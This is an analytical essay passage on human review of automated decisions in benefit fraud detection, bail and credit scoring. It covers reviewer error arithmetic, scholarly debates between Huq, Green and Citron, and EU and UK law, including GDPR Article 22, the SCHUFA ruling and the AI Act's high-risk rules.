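The hypothetical benefit agency has 6,500 flagged claims, of which 4,900 are honest. Suppose its reviewers clear 60% of the honest claims and wrongly clear 10% of the rest.

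| | Flags | Reviewers clear | Reviewers uphold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claims | 4,900 | 2,940 | 1,960 |
| Fraudulent claims | 1,600 | 160 | 1,440 |
| All flagged claims | 6,500 | 3,100 | 3,400 |

The reviewers spare 2,940 honest claimants and let 160 frauds through, which most people would consider a good trade-off. But about 58% of the flags they uphold are wrong. That may be tolerable if the agency responds to an upheld flag by asking for more documents, but an upheld flag would be a terrible basis for refusing the claim or calling the police.

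More generally, if reviewers clear a share *c* of false flags and a share *m* of true ones, then

odds that an upheld flag is right = odds before review × (1 − *m*)/(1 − *c*).

Here the multiplier is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and the odds that a flag is correct rise from 1,600:4,900 to 1,440:1,960. If the reviewers still wrongly cleared 10% of the true flags, they would have to clear about 71% of the false ones for half the upheld flags to be correct, and about 97% for nine in ten to be correct.

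At 20 minutes a case, the work takes about 2,170 hours, or 59 weeks for one person working 37 hours a week. At three minutes a case, it takes 325 hours, or about nine weeks. The agency will be tempted to choose the faster review, which would harm honest claimants if it made reviewers less accurate. If the share of false flags they cleared fell by half, to 30%, the agency would uphold flags against another 1,470 honest claimants, or one for every 75 minutes of staff time saved.

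A better detector would help more than faster reviewers. If the agency cut its false flags to about 1.6% of honest claims, the same reviewers would have 3,200 cases, which would take about 1,070 hours at 20 minutes each. About 69% of the flags they upheld would be correct. This supports the EDPS's view that review can't replace sound design.

### Ways to organise the review

An agency can have each reviewer record a provisional verdict before she sees the score. This protects her first impression from automation bias and creates a record of every case in which the score changed her mind. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers confidence scores but also wants training and testing to prevent excessive trust. Delaying the score is one way to serve both aims. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) mentions delayed predictions as a form of friction, a deliberate pause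 for reflection.

Showing the reviewer the software's verdict later doesn't help much with a police face search or a queue made up entirely of flagged claims, because the reviewer can infer the verdict from the fact that the face or claim is there. The hypothetical agency could mix in low-risk claims, as DWP does, but adding one for every flagged claim would double the 2,170 hours.

A second review also takes many hours, but it could remove many of the remaining errors. Suppose a second team, as accurate as the first, spent another 1,130 hours checking the 3,400 upheld flags and could clear any of them. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first team's, it would leave 784 false flags and 1,296 true ones, so about 38% of the remaining flags would be wrong. The gain would probably be smaller, because colleagues share the same training and files and may be misled by the same evidence. The EDPS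 recommends a second, independent reviewer for high-stakes decisions, along with a procedure for settling disagreements and a record of how often they occur. The procedure matters a great deal, because if both teams had to agree before clearing a flag, 3,136 honest claimants would remain under suspicion, far more than with one team.

The agency can measure reviewers' accuracy directly by planting old claims with known outcomes in the queue and counting how many they get right. It needs a fair number of these test cases. If reviewers clear 60 of 100 planted false flags, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 50% to 70%, and with only 20 cases the margin is about twice as wide. The agency also has to plant real frauds, or a reviewer who cleared everything would get a perfect score. The planted cases must look ordinary, because reviewers who recognise a test will take more care than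 usual. The EDPS recommends such tests where they would not affect individuals or make reviewers perform worse, but it doesn't report how much they improve review.

The cheapest design sends people only the uncertain cases and applies the software's confident outputs automatically. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy. If *p* is the probability that a claim is fraudulent, then

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

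*H* is 0 when the model gives one answer a 100% probability and 1 when it gives each answer 50%. With a threshold of 0.9, people would review only claims that the model gave roughly a 32% to 68% chance of being fraudulent. They would not see mistakes the model made with high confidence. Any refusal or freeze that followed automatically would also be a solely automated decision under the ICO's test.

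Sargeant and colleagues analyse two milder designs in which a person still decides every case, using hypothetical examples from consumer credit and reoffending. In selective abstention, the system withholds an uncertain prediction and the official decides without it. In selective friction, the official sees the prediction with a yellow warning. Predictions are often less certain for groups with less data, so abstention would send more people from those groups into a slower process that depends more on which official they get. Abstention also relies on unaided officials doing better in uncertain cases, which is doubtful for reoffending, because nobody knows who will reoffend. Sargeant and colleagues consider friction easier to defend under UK law but are unsure whether it improves decisions.

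Both designs depend on an uncertainty score that the organisation can trust. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used eight configurations of a language model to sort 1,200 questions from the UK Parliament into policy topics. Their accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but under the same score threshold, the share of answers that would go to a person ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. The study didn't involve fraud flags, and its scores weren't calibrated probabilities, but an agency could easily make the mistake of applying one threshold across configurations of its own model. Comparing answers from several configurations isn't a dependable alternative, because on 191 questions all eight gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one.

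### Why a low override rate alone proves nothing

Good reviewers would rarely override software that is usually right, so a low override rate does not prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping, although critics often treat it as proof. In the Western Australian trial of live face recognition, officers who checked the alerts perfectly would have rejected only about 4% of them. If the reviewers at the hypothetical agency cleared 4% of their 6,500 flags, they would leave at least 4,640 honest claimants under suspicion. The override rate is the same in both cases, so identifying which reviewers are failing requires knowing what share of the flags are false.

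A high override rate doesn't prove that review is good either. The reviewers in the example override about 48% of flags, but if they cleared the same share at random, three-quarters of the flags they upheld would still be wrong, the same proportion as before the review. In 2019 the ICO told reviewers not to "routinely" apply automated recommendations. "Routinely" has to mean without thought, because someone who carefully examines a good system's outputs will agree with most of them.

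To judge the reviewers, the agency needs to know which flags were wrong, and it can't learn that from the reviewers' own verdicts. The EDPS suggests auditing a fixed sample of decisions, such as 10%, that includes different kinds of outcome. A fresh examiner could recheck 340 of the 3,400 upheld flags in about 113 hours. If she made no mistakes, she would find about 196 honest claimants among the 340.

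## The case against relying on human decision-makers and reviewers

An agency that audits its reviewers may find that they catch few errors or add new ones. Two groups of critics expect this but disagree about what to do. One group thinks a well-designed automated system often treats people better than an official would. The other distrusts both the system and the official who checks it, and would require an agency to prove that the two work together before using them on anyone.

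### What a right to a human decision would consist of

Huq notes in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people take part in every automated decision, because engineers choose the type of model, select its training data and keep it running. If any human involvement were enough to satisfy a right to a human decision, every system would satisfy it and the right would benefit nobody. He therefore defines it as a right to human judgment after the system has classified someone. If software refused a woman's benefit claim, she could insist that an official look at it again, and the agency couldn't answer that an engineer had already set the threshold.

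He considers only state decisions that officials make in large numbers, with plenty of past data and something measurable to predict. Bail and benefit claims qualify, but most trials don't, because they raise moral questions that he thinks machines can't settle. His disagreement with people who want human verdicts is therefore narrower than it may seem, and is mostly about bail, parole and welfare.

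### Why Huq finds the justifications wanting

Of the justifications for relying on human decision-makers, he finds accuracy the easiest to dismiss. American courts interpret the constitutional guarantee of due process as requiring procedures that keep errors to an acceptable level across many cases, not as a promise that every decision will be correct. Software meets that standard better than officials do if it makes fewer errors.

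People may also want to take part in decisions about them, even when doing so doesn't change the outcome. Huq doubts that this wish can support a right. The closest right in American law is a defendant's right to a lawyer, which mostly protects her choice of who speaks for her. He adds that a summary hearing before a powerful stranger can be more humiliating than a decision by an impersonal machine.

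Catherine Taylor's case, which Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, is harder for him. An automated background check wrongly flagged Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she lost federal housing assistance until one conscientious official looked into it. This seems to be exactly what human review is for. Huq accepts that the case is troubling but asks what would happen if everyone in her position had a right to human review. Some people with good grounds wouldn't appeal, some without them would, and the official would have to tell the valid appeals from the invalid ones.

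Human review of appeals can add more errors than it corrects. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and appeals come from 50 of those 100 and from 90 of the 900 it rightly refused. If the reviewing official grants 80% of the appeals from people wrongly refused and 30% of the others, she corrects 40 errors and makes 27 new ones. If she grants half of the others, she makes 45 new errors, more than she corrects. Huq borrows the term "undue process" for an extra step that does more harm than good. He points to studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk tool made its predictions less accurate overall.

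Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad, which many people would dispute. Wrongly refusing someone housing may leave her homeless, while wrongly granting it spends public money and may displace someone else in the queue. If the first error is twice as bad as the second, the appeals are worthwhile even when the official grants half of those that should fail. Huq is right that reversing a correct decision does harm, which in a bail case may be a serious violent crime. But his argument requires a judgment about how to weigh the two kinds of error, and a net error rate doesn't provide one.

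He also argues that new reasons often can't matter, because the law has already fixed which facts count. If a benefit has an income limit, a sympathetic story won't raise it. But the recorded income may be wrong, or belong to someone else with the same name, and an appeal can correct that without making an exception to the rule.

Another objection to machine decisions is that they are based on the group a person resembles. Huq sees nothing wrong with this for predictions. Governments require seat belts because of what happens to drivers in general, and he sees no obvious reason why bail should need a different kind of evidence. He is more cautious about findings of past wrongdoing. Suppose nine in ten claims from one address are fraudulent, and an agency penalises an honest claimant who lives there. The evidence against her would have been the same whatever she had done. Penalties based on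 such evidence don't deter fraud, because claimants can't avoid them by being honest.

Huq thinks this does little to support a general right to a human decision, because deterrence is the state's concern and governments mostly use machine learning to predict. His answer fits fraud detection badly, because an accusation such as "she lied on her form" is a claim about the past, even though the fraud score behind it may look like a prediction. An agency could use the score to decide whose payslips to check and still owe a person evidence about her own conduct before accusing her.

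He also dismisses the idea that individual rights would restrain powerful institutions. Scattered claimants seldom have the means to use such rights together, and he would rather attack concentrations of power directly. He suggests frequent audits to guard against officials who trust machines too readily.

### A well-calibrated machine

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. He uses the phrase loosely to mean a decision by a tool that doesn't rely on flawed training data, meets the common standards of its industry, and respects due process, privacy and equality. A claimant who won such a case would get a better system rather than a human decision. He thinks many of the tools governments were using in 2020 would fail this test. He would also not let machines make decisions when the data are too poor, when nothing measurable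 corresponds to what officials want to know, or when the question is moral.

Statisticians use "calibration" more narrowly, to mean that events happen as often as the scores imply. If a bail tool gives each of 200 defendants a 30% chance of missing their court date, about 60 should miss it. If 100 do, the tool understates the risk, and a judge who relies on it will release people she would otherwise have detained.

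A useful tool has to be calibrated and also separate defendants who will return to court from those who won't. If a quarter of all defendants miss court, a tool that gave everybody a score of 25% would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it wouldn't distinguish one defendant from another.

A calibrated tool can also treat groups very differently. In this invented example, a tool scores every defendant either 60% or 20%, and in both groups each score exactly matches the actual rate among the defendants who received it.

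| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 60%: would miss court | 300 | 150 |
| Scored 60%: would return | 200 | 100 |
| Scored 20%: would miss court | 100 | 150 |
| Scored 20%: would return | 400 | 600 |

If judges detain everyone with the higher score, they detain 200 of the 600 people in group A who would have returned, or 33%. In group B they detain 100 of 700, or 14%. A given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups, yet a defendant who would have returned is more than twice as likely to be detained in group A. This happens because more people in group A miss court. When groups differ in this way, a tool that makes mistakes generally can't be calibrated for each group and also have the same false positive and false negative rates across groups.

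Huq regards the uneven distribution of errors as a problem of equity rather than accuracy. He says that handing the decision back to people doesn't solve it, because human judges can distribute their errors just as unevenly and may make more of them. That is a fair point about errors, but his proposed right still lacks a definite standard, because a court enforcing it would have to decide which kind of equality a well-calibrated tool must achieve.

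### The New York bail study

Much of the optimism about machines comes from research on bail, where a judge has to predict what a defendant will do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used records of about 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to compare judges' decisions with those that software would have made. They trained the software on the charge and the defendant's criminal record and age, but not race, and tested it on cases left out of the training data. The main outcome was whether the defendant came back to court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk.

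Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the software rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court. But comparisons between judges and software are limited by the selective labels problem. Researchers can see how a defendant behaved only if a judge released her, so they don't know whether the people who were jailed would have returned to court.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases the 60 whose families have come to court to support them and jails the other 40. Six of the 60 miss their court date, so software with no data on family support would estimate that 10% of people with this record miss court. If 16 of the jailed defendants would also have missed it, the true figure is 22%. A researcher who assumed 10% for everyone would conclude that the judge had jailed 40 people needlessly, even though family support had helped her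 predict who would return to court.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by using differences between judges. The courts assigned cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court, while a strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. The researcher has the software pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. Whether those ten missed court is on record, because the judge released them. If eight of them did, the software's remaining 80 include only ten who missed court, compared with the strict judge's 14. The researcher doesn't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done to make this comparison.

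This comparison works only when the software jails more people than the lenient judges did. To estimate what would happen if software chose freely whom to jail, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records. They then checked how much the results depended on that assumption. In one simulation, the software could either cut crime (mainly missed court dates in these data) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Violent crime and racial disparities could also fall.

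The judges released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those missed court. For every 1,000 defendants, the software could have prevented up to 28 of roughly 112 missed court dates, or kept up to 111 of the 264 jailed defendants out of jail. These gains are large, but they are alternatives. To choose between them, someone has to decide how much liberty a missed court date is worth, which can't be determined from the bail records.

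The gains come from a simulation, and no court handed its decisions to the software. Huq, who cites the study in support of machines, calls the bail example ambiguous because police, prosecutors and courts might respond to a more precise tool by using detention more often or less wisely. The study also compares the software with unaided judges, so it doesn't show what happens when judges see a score and decide for themselves.

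Not every risk tool beats people easily. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants. Their predictions of who would reoffend were 62% accurate, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American courts use. In the paper's own experiments, the algorithms had a clearer advantage when participants got no immediate feedback, or when both participants and algorithms had more information about each defendant. Judges rarely get immediate feedback, so these results are probably the fairer test, but the participants still judged short written profiles rather than people in a courtroom.

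### Judges who disagree with one another

Even a judge who is right on average may be unfair to individual defendants. Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the bail study, notes that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that the same judge varies from day to day. In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), Cass Sunstein, a co-author of *Noise*, argues for algorithms on this basis. An algorithm with fixed settings gives the same answer to the same facts, so a defendant's liberty doesn't depend on which courtroom she enters, and errors due to chance variation disappear.

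*Noise* expresses the benefit in a formula that applies when a judgment has a correct value:

average squared error = bias² + noise².

Bias is the average error, and noise is how much judgments scatter around their own average. Suppose a defendant's true risk of missing court is 20%, and two judges put it at 10% and 30%. Their average is right, so the bias is zero, but the noise is 10 percentage points and the average squared error is 100. Software that always estimated 25% would have no noise, a bias of 5 and a squared error of only 25. If it always estimated 35%, the squared error would be 225, and everyone with those facts would get the same wrong estimate. Removing noise helps, but an agency still has to check that the software hasn't introduced a larger bias. Sunstein accepts that algorithms can encode discrimination.

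Huq uses US federal sentencing as a natural experiment. Judges had to follow guidelines that turned the facts of an offence into a range of sentences, and he treats those guidelines as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, differences between judges rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial gaps also widened. He concedes that disparity alone doesn't prove a sentence wrong. Two judges may disagree because one has noticed something the guidelines leave out, although that explanation is hard to believe when the differences correspond to defendants' race.

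### Review as false assurance

A critic can doubt human reviewers without trusting the algorithms they oversee. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials must keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice, and others require human involvement to be meaningful.

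Green thinks policies that require human oversight all assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence doesn't support. A ban on solely automated decisions doesn't apply if an official formally approves each output, no matter how much the output influences her. Discretion helps only if officials override the algorithm in the right cases, and often they don't. Making human involvement meaningful usually means giving officials explanations, training and authority, which haven't reliably solved the problem.

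His other complaint is that the policies make bad systems seem acceptable. A legislature worried about a faulty fraud detector can require a human reviewer and let the agency go ahead, without anyone having to ask whether the detector should exist. If it harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the reviewer, who may have had little real control.

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using any algorithm for that decision and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process and could withhold approval. The hypothetical benefit agency would have to show in trials that its reviewers clear 60% of false flags when working at the speed it intended to pay for. If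 they cleared only 30%, it would have to change the design or abandon it.

This is the most practical proposal on either side, because it replaces a dispute about human nature with a test that an agency can fail. But reviewers may be more careful in a trial than after years on the job, and fraudsters change their methods, so the agency would have to repeat the tests. Public approval can also favor the worse method. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, gave up a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes in 2018 and went back to human judgment, which found far fewer of them. And unless the existing human procedure has to pass the same test, an agency could keep a bad one merely because it was there first.

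In *Humans in the Loop*, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) attribute part of the problem to vague laws. Adding a person to a machine may combine the weaknesses of both, rather than the strengths as lawmakers often assume. The person may be too bored to notice errors, and the machine too rigid to handle unusual cases. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for the person. She might correct errors, keep things going when the system fails, justify the decision, protect the affected person's dignity, or take responsibility. She might also serve as a sign that someone is in charge, slow the process down, preserve a human job, or help people deal with the system.

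These roles need different arrangements. A person meant to slow decisions down should have time and no quota, while one who helps claimants use the system should answer quickly. An employee who listens kindly may protect a claimant's dignity but lack the skill to find a fault in the model. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state what the person is for and then regulate the human and the machine as one system. If a rule asks only for "a human in the loop", an agency can pick the cheapest role and claim credit for the others.

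In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron described a similar danger in much simpler software. Programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into a Colorado benefits system, which then made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. One rule denied medical coverage to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that weren't in the law. A caseworker who followed the screen carefully would have applied that rule to every patient.

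American law normally requires agencies to announce new rules and take public comments, and to give people notice and some kind of hearing when deciding their individual cases. Citron argues that automation blurs the line between making rules and deciding cases. A programmer who mistranslates a rule into code has in effect made a new one, but the public never gets to comment on it, and the hearing officer may not know it exists.

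Citron proposes remedies for both individual cases and the system as a whole. Systems should keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that an agency can tell claimants why it refused them. Hearing officers should learn that automated systems make mistakes, and should explain in detail any reliance on them. Agencies should also test their software, open the code to inspection, and avoid automating decisions that call for discretion. Citron keeps individual hearings but doesn't expect them to uncover 900 bad rules, because each hearing examines only one claimant's case.

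### What these critics leave unanswered

Defenders of human decisions reply that a court owes the accused more than accuracy. Judges exclude a confession that police obtained by torture even if other evidence shows it to be true, although admitting such confessions would convict more of the guilty. This reply has little force against Huq on verdicts, because he already leaves most trials to people. It is stronger on bail, which he counts among the decisions machines could make.

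Institutional checks may come too late for the person wronged today. An agency can test its system, publish the results and improve the next version while Catherine Taylor has nowhere to live. Tests may also miss rare errors, even though the person affected knows at once that something is wrong. If a fault affects one claimant in 10,000, a random audit of 340 decisions has only about a 3% chance of including one of them.

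Huq's answer is that criminal courts accept they will convict some innocent people, so an error doesn't by itself show that the state has wronged someone. He asks instead whether the system that classified her was flawed, and his remedy for a flawed system is a better one. But criminal courts also let convicted people appeal. A judge who answered a man's new evidence of innocence by saying that the court's overall error rate was acceptable would miss the point of his appeal. An agency that tells Taylor its background checks are usually accurate makes the same mistake.

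Under Green's or Citron's proposals, an agency could offer both testing and appeals, and Citron plainly wants both, but the two compete for money and attention. If the agency can fund either 1,000 hours of testing or 1,000 hours of appeals, Huq would usually choose testing, since it can help every later claimant. That seems right when the same fault affects many people but wrong when each error has its own cause, such as a mistyped date or a criminal record matched to the wrong person, and most large systems produce both kinds of error.

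### Where the positions part

The dispute comes down to four questions, and people who agree on one often disagree on another.

| | Right to a human decision | Qualified human review | Better machine | Institutional oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a human decision have value apart from accuracy? | Yes, above all in verdicts and sentences | Perhaps, but the case rests on preventing errors | Not enough to support a general right | Perhaps, which may be a reason not to automate |
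| Where does the real decision happen? | Where someone judges the individual case | Where a reviewer can still change the result | Largely in the design and the training data | In the choice to adopt the system, and in its code |
| Do reviewers catch errors? | The core argument doesn't depend on it | Yes, with enough skill, time and authority | Often they add more than they remove | Nobody should assume so without evidence |
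| Does a named human clarify responsibility? | Yes, because she can answer to the person she judged | Yes, if she really had control | Less important than a system that works | Often she hides the responsibility of the agency and the seller |

Only the question about reviewers is purely factual, and the answer probably varies with the task. Evidence, such as how often an official departs from the score she sees, can also help identify where the decision is really made. Whether a human decision has value of its own is a moral question that more accurate software won't settle. Responsibility depends partly on the law, which can assign it to the reviewer, the agency or the company that built the system.

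## European Union and United Kingdom law on automated decisions

When someone loses money or liberty after being flagged by a computer, their legal rights often depend on whether a machine or a person made the decision. Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives extra protection against solely automated decisions, so an organisation can avoid the strictest rules by having an official take the final step. Courts and legislators have therefore had to work out when the official's involvement is genuine. The EU's 2024 AI Act mostly avoids this problem because its duties depend on what an AI system is used for.

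### The rule in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when three conditions hold: a person is subject to a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that Article 22 is a prohibition, although its text grants a "right". An organisation can therefore break it even if nobody complains, so it also protects claimants who don't know that a model flagged them.

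An organisation may still decide automatically if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards, which according to the CJEU include the same rights, as well as measures to minimise errors and prevent discrimination. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as someone's health, ethnicity or fingerprints.

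Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which a law may authorise automated decisions. Recitals only explain the regulation's purposes and guide its interpretation, so a benefit agency that wants software to stop payments without an official's involvement needs legislation that permits this. That legislation must also respect human rights. In 2020, a Dutch court struck down the rules behind SyRI, a system for finding welfare fraud, because they violated human rights.

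Banks may find it harder to justify automated decisions. Consent is a poor basis for fraud checks, because fraudsters would withhold it. A bank can argue that it has to block suspicious payments to perform its contract with the customer, but it may then have to show why a person couldn't make the decision, for instance because stolen money is moved out of reach within seconds.

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed making it easier for organisations to automate decisions. Article 22 would become a list of cases in which they may do so, and the contract exception would apply even if a person could have made the decision instead. The proposal has not become law. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, an online guide to the legislation, gives the original 2016 wording as still in force in the EU.

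### When a score becomes the decision

In the CJEU's case, a lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan after a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and remove entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

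If SCHUFA was right that only the lender had made a decision, nobody could tell OQ why she had been refused the loan. SCHUFA would not have to explain the refusal, and the lender couldn't explain the score because SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision.

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning in Article 22 and can include the result of a calculation about someone's ability to pay.
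2. SCHUFA produced that result by profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person.
3. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low, so the score significantly affected the applicant.
4. A score that plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit is therefore a decision under Article 22, even though another company acts on it.

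The test is whether the other company "draws strongly" on the score, which goes further than the usual short description of Article 22. For example, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, published by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, tells the public that processing is automated if it happens without human intervention. Taken literally, that would let an organisation avoid the rule by employing someone to click a button. After the SCHUFA ruling, Article 22 still applies to the agency that produced the score if the other company nearly always follows it, even when an employee there makes the final decision.

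The Court didn't define how strongly a decision must draw on a score to meet its test. Suppose two banks each refuse 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. At one, staff check every applicant's income and debts and find that 97 can't afford the loan. At the other, staff look only at the score and make three exceptions for long-standing customers. Only the second bank clearly draws strongly on the score, despite the identical refusal rates. A better test would be whether staff would have made the same decisions without the score.

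It is also unclear how far the ruling applies inside a single organisation. The Court was concerned about circumvention where the applicant, the scorer and the lender are three separate parties. A benefit agency that builds its own fraud model can explain its own scores, so the gap in protection is smaller. But if its caseworkers refuse nearly every flagged claim, the agency evades Article 22 as effectively as a lender that buys its scores. The broad meaning of "decision" gives the claimant a good argument that the flag decided her case.

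The law firm Michalsons explains that the CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law authorised credit scoring. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of scores but not their creation. A company that sells fraud scores may also be making automated decisions itself if banks block nearly every payment above a certain score, and it would then need one of the three exceptions.

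### What the affected person can find out

Someone who faces a solely automated decision can ask the organisation for meaningful information about the logic behind it. The CJEU explained what this requires in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment suggested the customer might not pay.

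The Court held that the credit agency must explain, in terms the customer can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Providing the algorithm or describing every step in the calculation isn't enough, because most people couldn't use either. The Court suggested that the agency could say how much different personal data would have changed the result.

A benefit agency could follow that suggestion by telling a claimant, "We would not have flagged your claim if the rent you declared had matched your landlord's figure." This would help honest claimants send the right document, but it would also show dishonest ones what to forge. In a similar conflict over trade secrets, the Court held that an organisation that objects to disclosure must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests in the particular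 case. National laws can restrict access to information when this is necessary to prevent crime, so a fraud department may be able to withhold more than a credit agency, though it would still have to justify what it withheld.

The right to this explanation applies only when the decision is solely automated, so an organisation owes less information about its software if an employee takes a meaningful part in the decision. That employee may be able to give her own reasons, but she often can't say why the software sent her the case.

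### Police and passenger checks

The Law Enforcement Directive, rather than the GDPR, applies to police when they investigate crime. Article 11 of the directive requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises them. The GDPR's exceptions for contracts and consent don't apply, which makes sense because a suspect has little power to bargain with the police. The authorising law must at least let the person obtain human intervention. Article 11 also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnicity.

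Article 11 doesn't describe what the human has to do. The CJEU was much more specific about human review of airline passenger data in Ligue des droits humains, a 2022 case brought by a Belgian human rights group. Airlines in the EU send booking data to national passenger information units, which compare the data with police databases and with criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. The directive that set up the scheme requires staff to review each match individually and prohibits the authorities from taking adverse decisions against passengers solely because of the automated processing.

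The Court cited figures from 2018 and 2019 showing that individual reviewers judged at least five out of six people identified by the automated checks to be false matches. This is good evidence that the software alone was a very poor basis for stopping anyone. It is weaker evidence that the reviewers were accurate, because the figures come from their own judgments.

The Court allowed the scheme to continue under strict conditions and said that its suitability depended essentially on the review working properly. Countries must give reviewers clear and objective criteria, and staff must keep records so that others can check whether they acted lawfully. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result. The criteria for selecting passengers must take account of facts that point to innocence as well as guilt.

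The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that could change the selection criteria without human intervention or review. It pointed out that if nobody can say why a program produced a match, a reviewer can't examine the match properly and a passenger will struggle to challenge it in court. These conditions apply to passenger data and don't directly bind a police force that searches photographs or predicts reoffending. But the reasoning would apply to any system whose matches are mostly wrong.

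### Rules that depend on a system's purpose

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and classifies others as high-risk. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must meet safety requirements. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. The table shows those most relevant to criminal justice and fraud.

| Area | Uses that the Act treats as high-risk |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely, for example by comparing a face on a camera with a database |
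| Public benefits | Assessing who is eligible, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming benefits |
| Credit | Assessing an individual's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud |
| Policing | Assessing the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, and profiling people during investigations |
| Courts | Helping judges to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case |

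A system can still be high-risk under the AI Act when a person makes the final decision. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human review doesn't change. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would make little sense for that oversight to exempt them.

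The Act exempts systems that have little influence on the decision. A provider can claim this exemption if its system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects departures from past patterns of decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The draft guidelines interpret these conditions narrowly. Software that returns incomplete forms to applicants or shows a benefit officer the relevant legal provisions could qualify, but software that recommends a result in the officer's case could not.

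Profiling removes the exemption. Scoring an individual claimant for fraud is profiling because it uses her personal data to evaluate her likely behaviour, so a benefit agency that does this for a purpose listed in Annex III can't claim the exemption by calling the score preparatory. Under the guidelines, using software to assess a shipment's risk from its route, contents and container number isn't profiling, because the software evaluates goods rather than a person. A provider also can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the guidelines treat the parts as one system if together they materially influence a decision about someone.

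This approach is easier to enforce than the SCHUFA test because a regulator can read a provider's description of what its software does without having to find out how much thousands of employees rely on it. But the provider judges for itself whether the exemption applies, and it has an incentive to describe an influential score as a minor aid. The guidelines also can't settle a dispute, since they aren't binding and only the CJEU can interpret the Act with final authority, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out. The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by October.

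### The exception for financial fraud

The Act's entry on creditworthiness classifies a bank's credit-scoring system as high-risk but exempts systems used to detect financial fraud. The recitals extend the same treatment to fraud-detection systems in financial services that EU law provides for. A bank can therefore block payments with software that doesn't have to meet the Act's human oversight requirements, even though a frozen account may hurt a customer more than a refused loan.

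The need for speed is a sensible reason not to require human review before the software blocks a payment. It does little to justify exempting the software from rules on testing, accuracy and record-keeping, because those rules would not slow payments down.

The entry on public benefits contains no equivalent exception, so a welfare agency can't rely on the wording that protects banks. The agency might still argue that its model only chooses which claims to investigate and doesn't assess eligibility. That argument is weak if a flag stops the claimant's money, because the entry also covers reducing and revoking benefits.

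The policing entry covers private companies only if they act on behalf of the authorities. In an example from the draft guidelines, an accounting firm uses AI to detect money laundering because the law obliges it to. The firm acts on its own behalf, so its system isn't high-risk under this entry. That would change if the police delegated part of an investigation to the firm or asked for its help in a specific case. A bank could therefore fall outside the entry when it screens all its customers, but inside it when it profiles one customer at a detective's request.

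### Overseers and the two-person check

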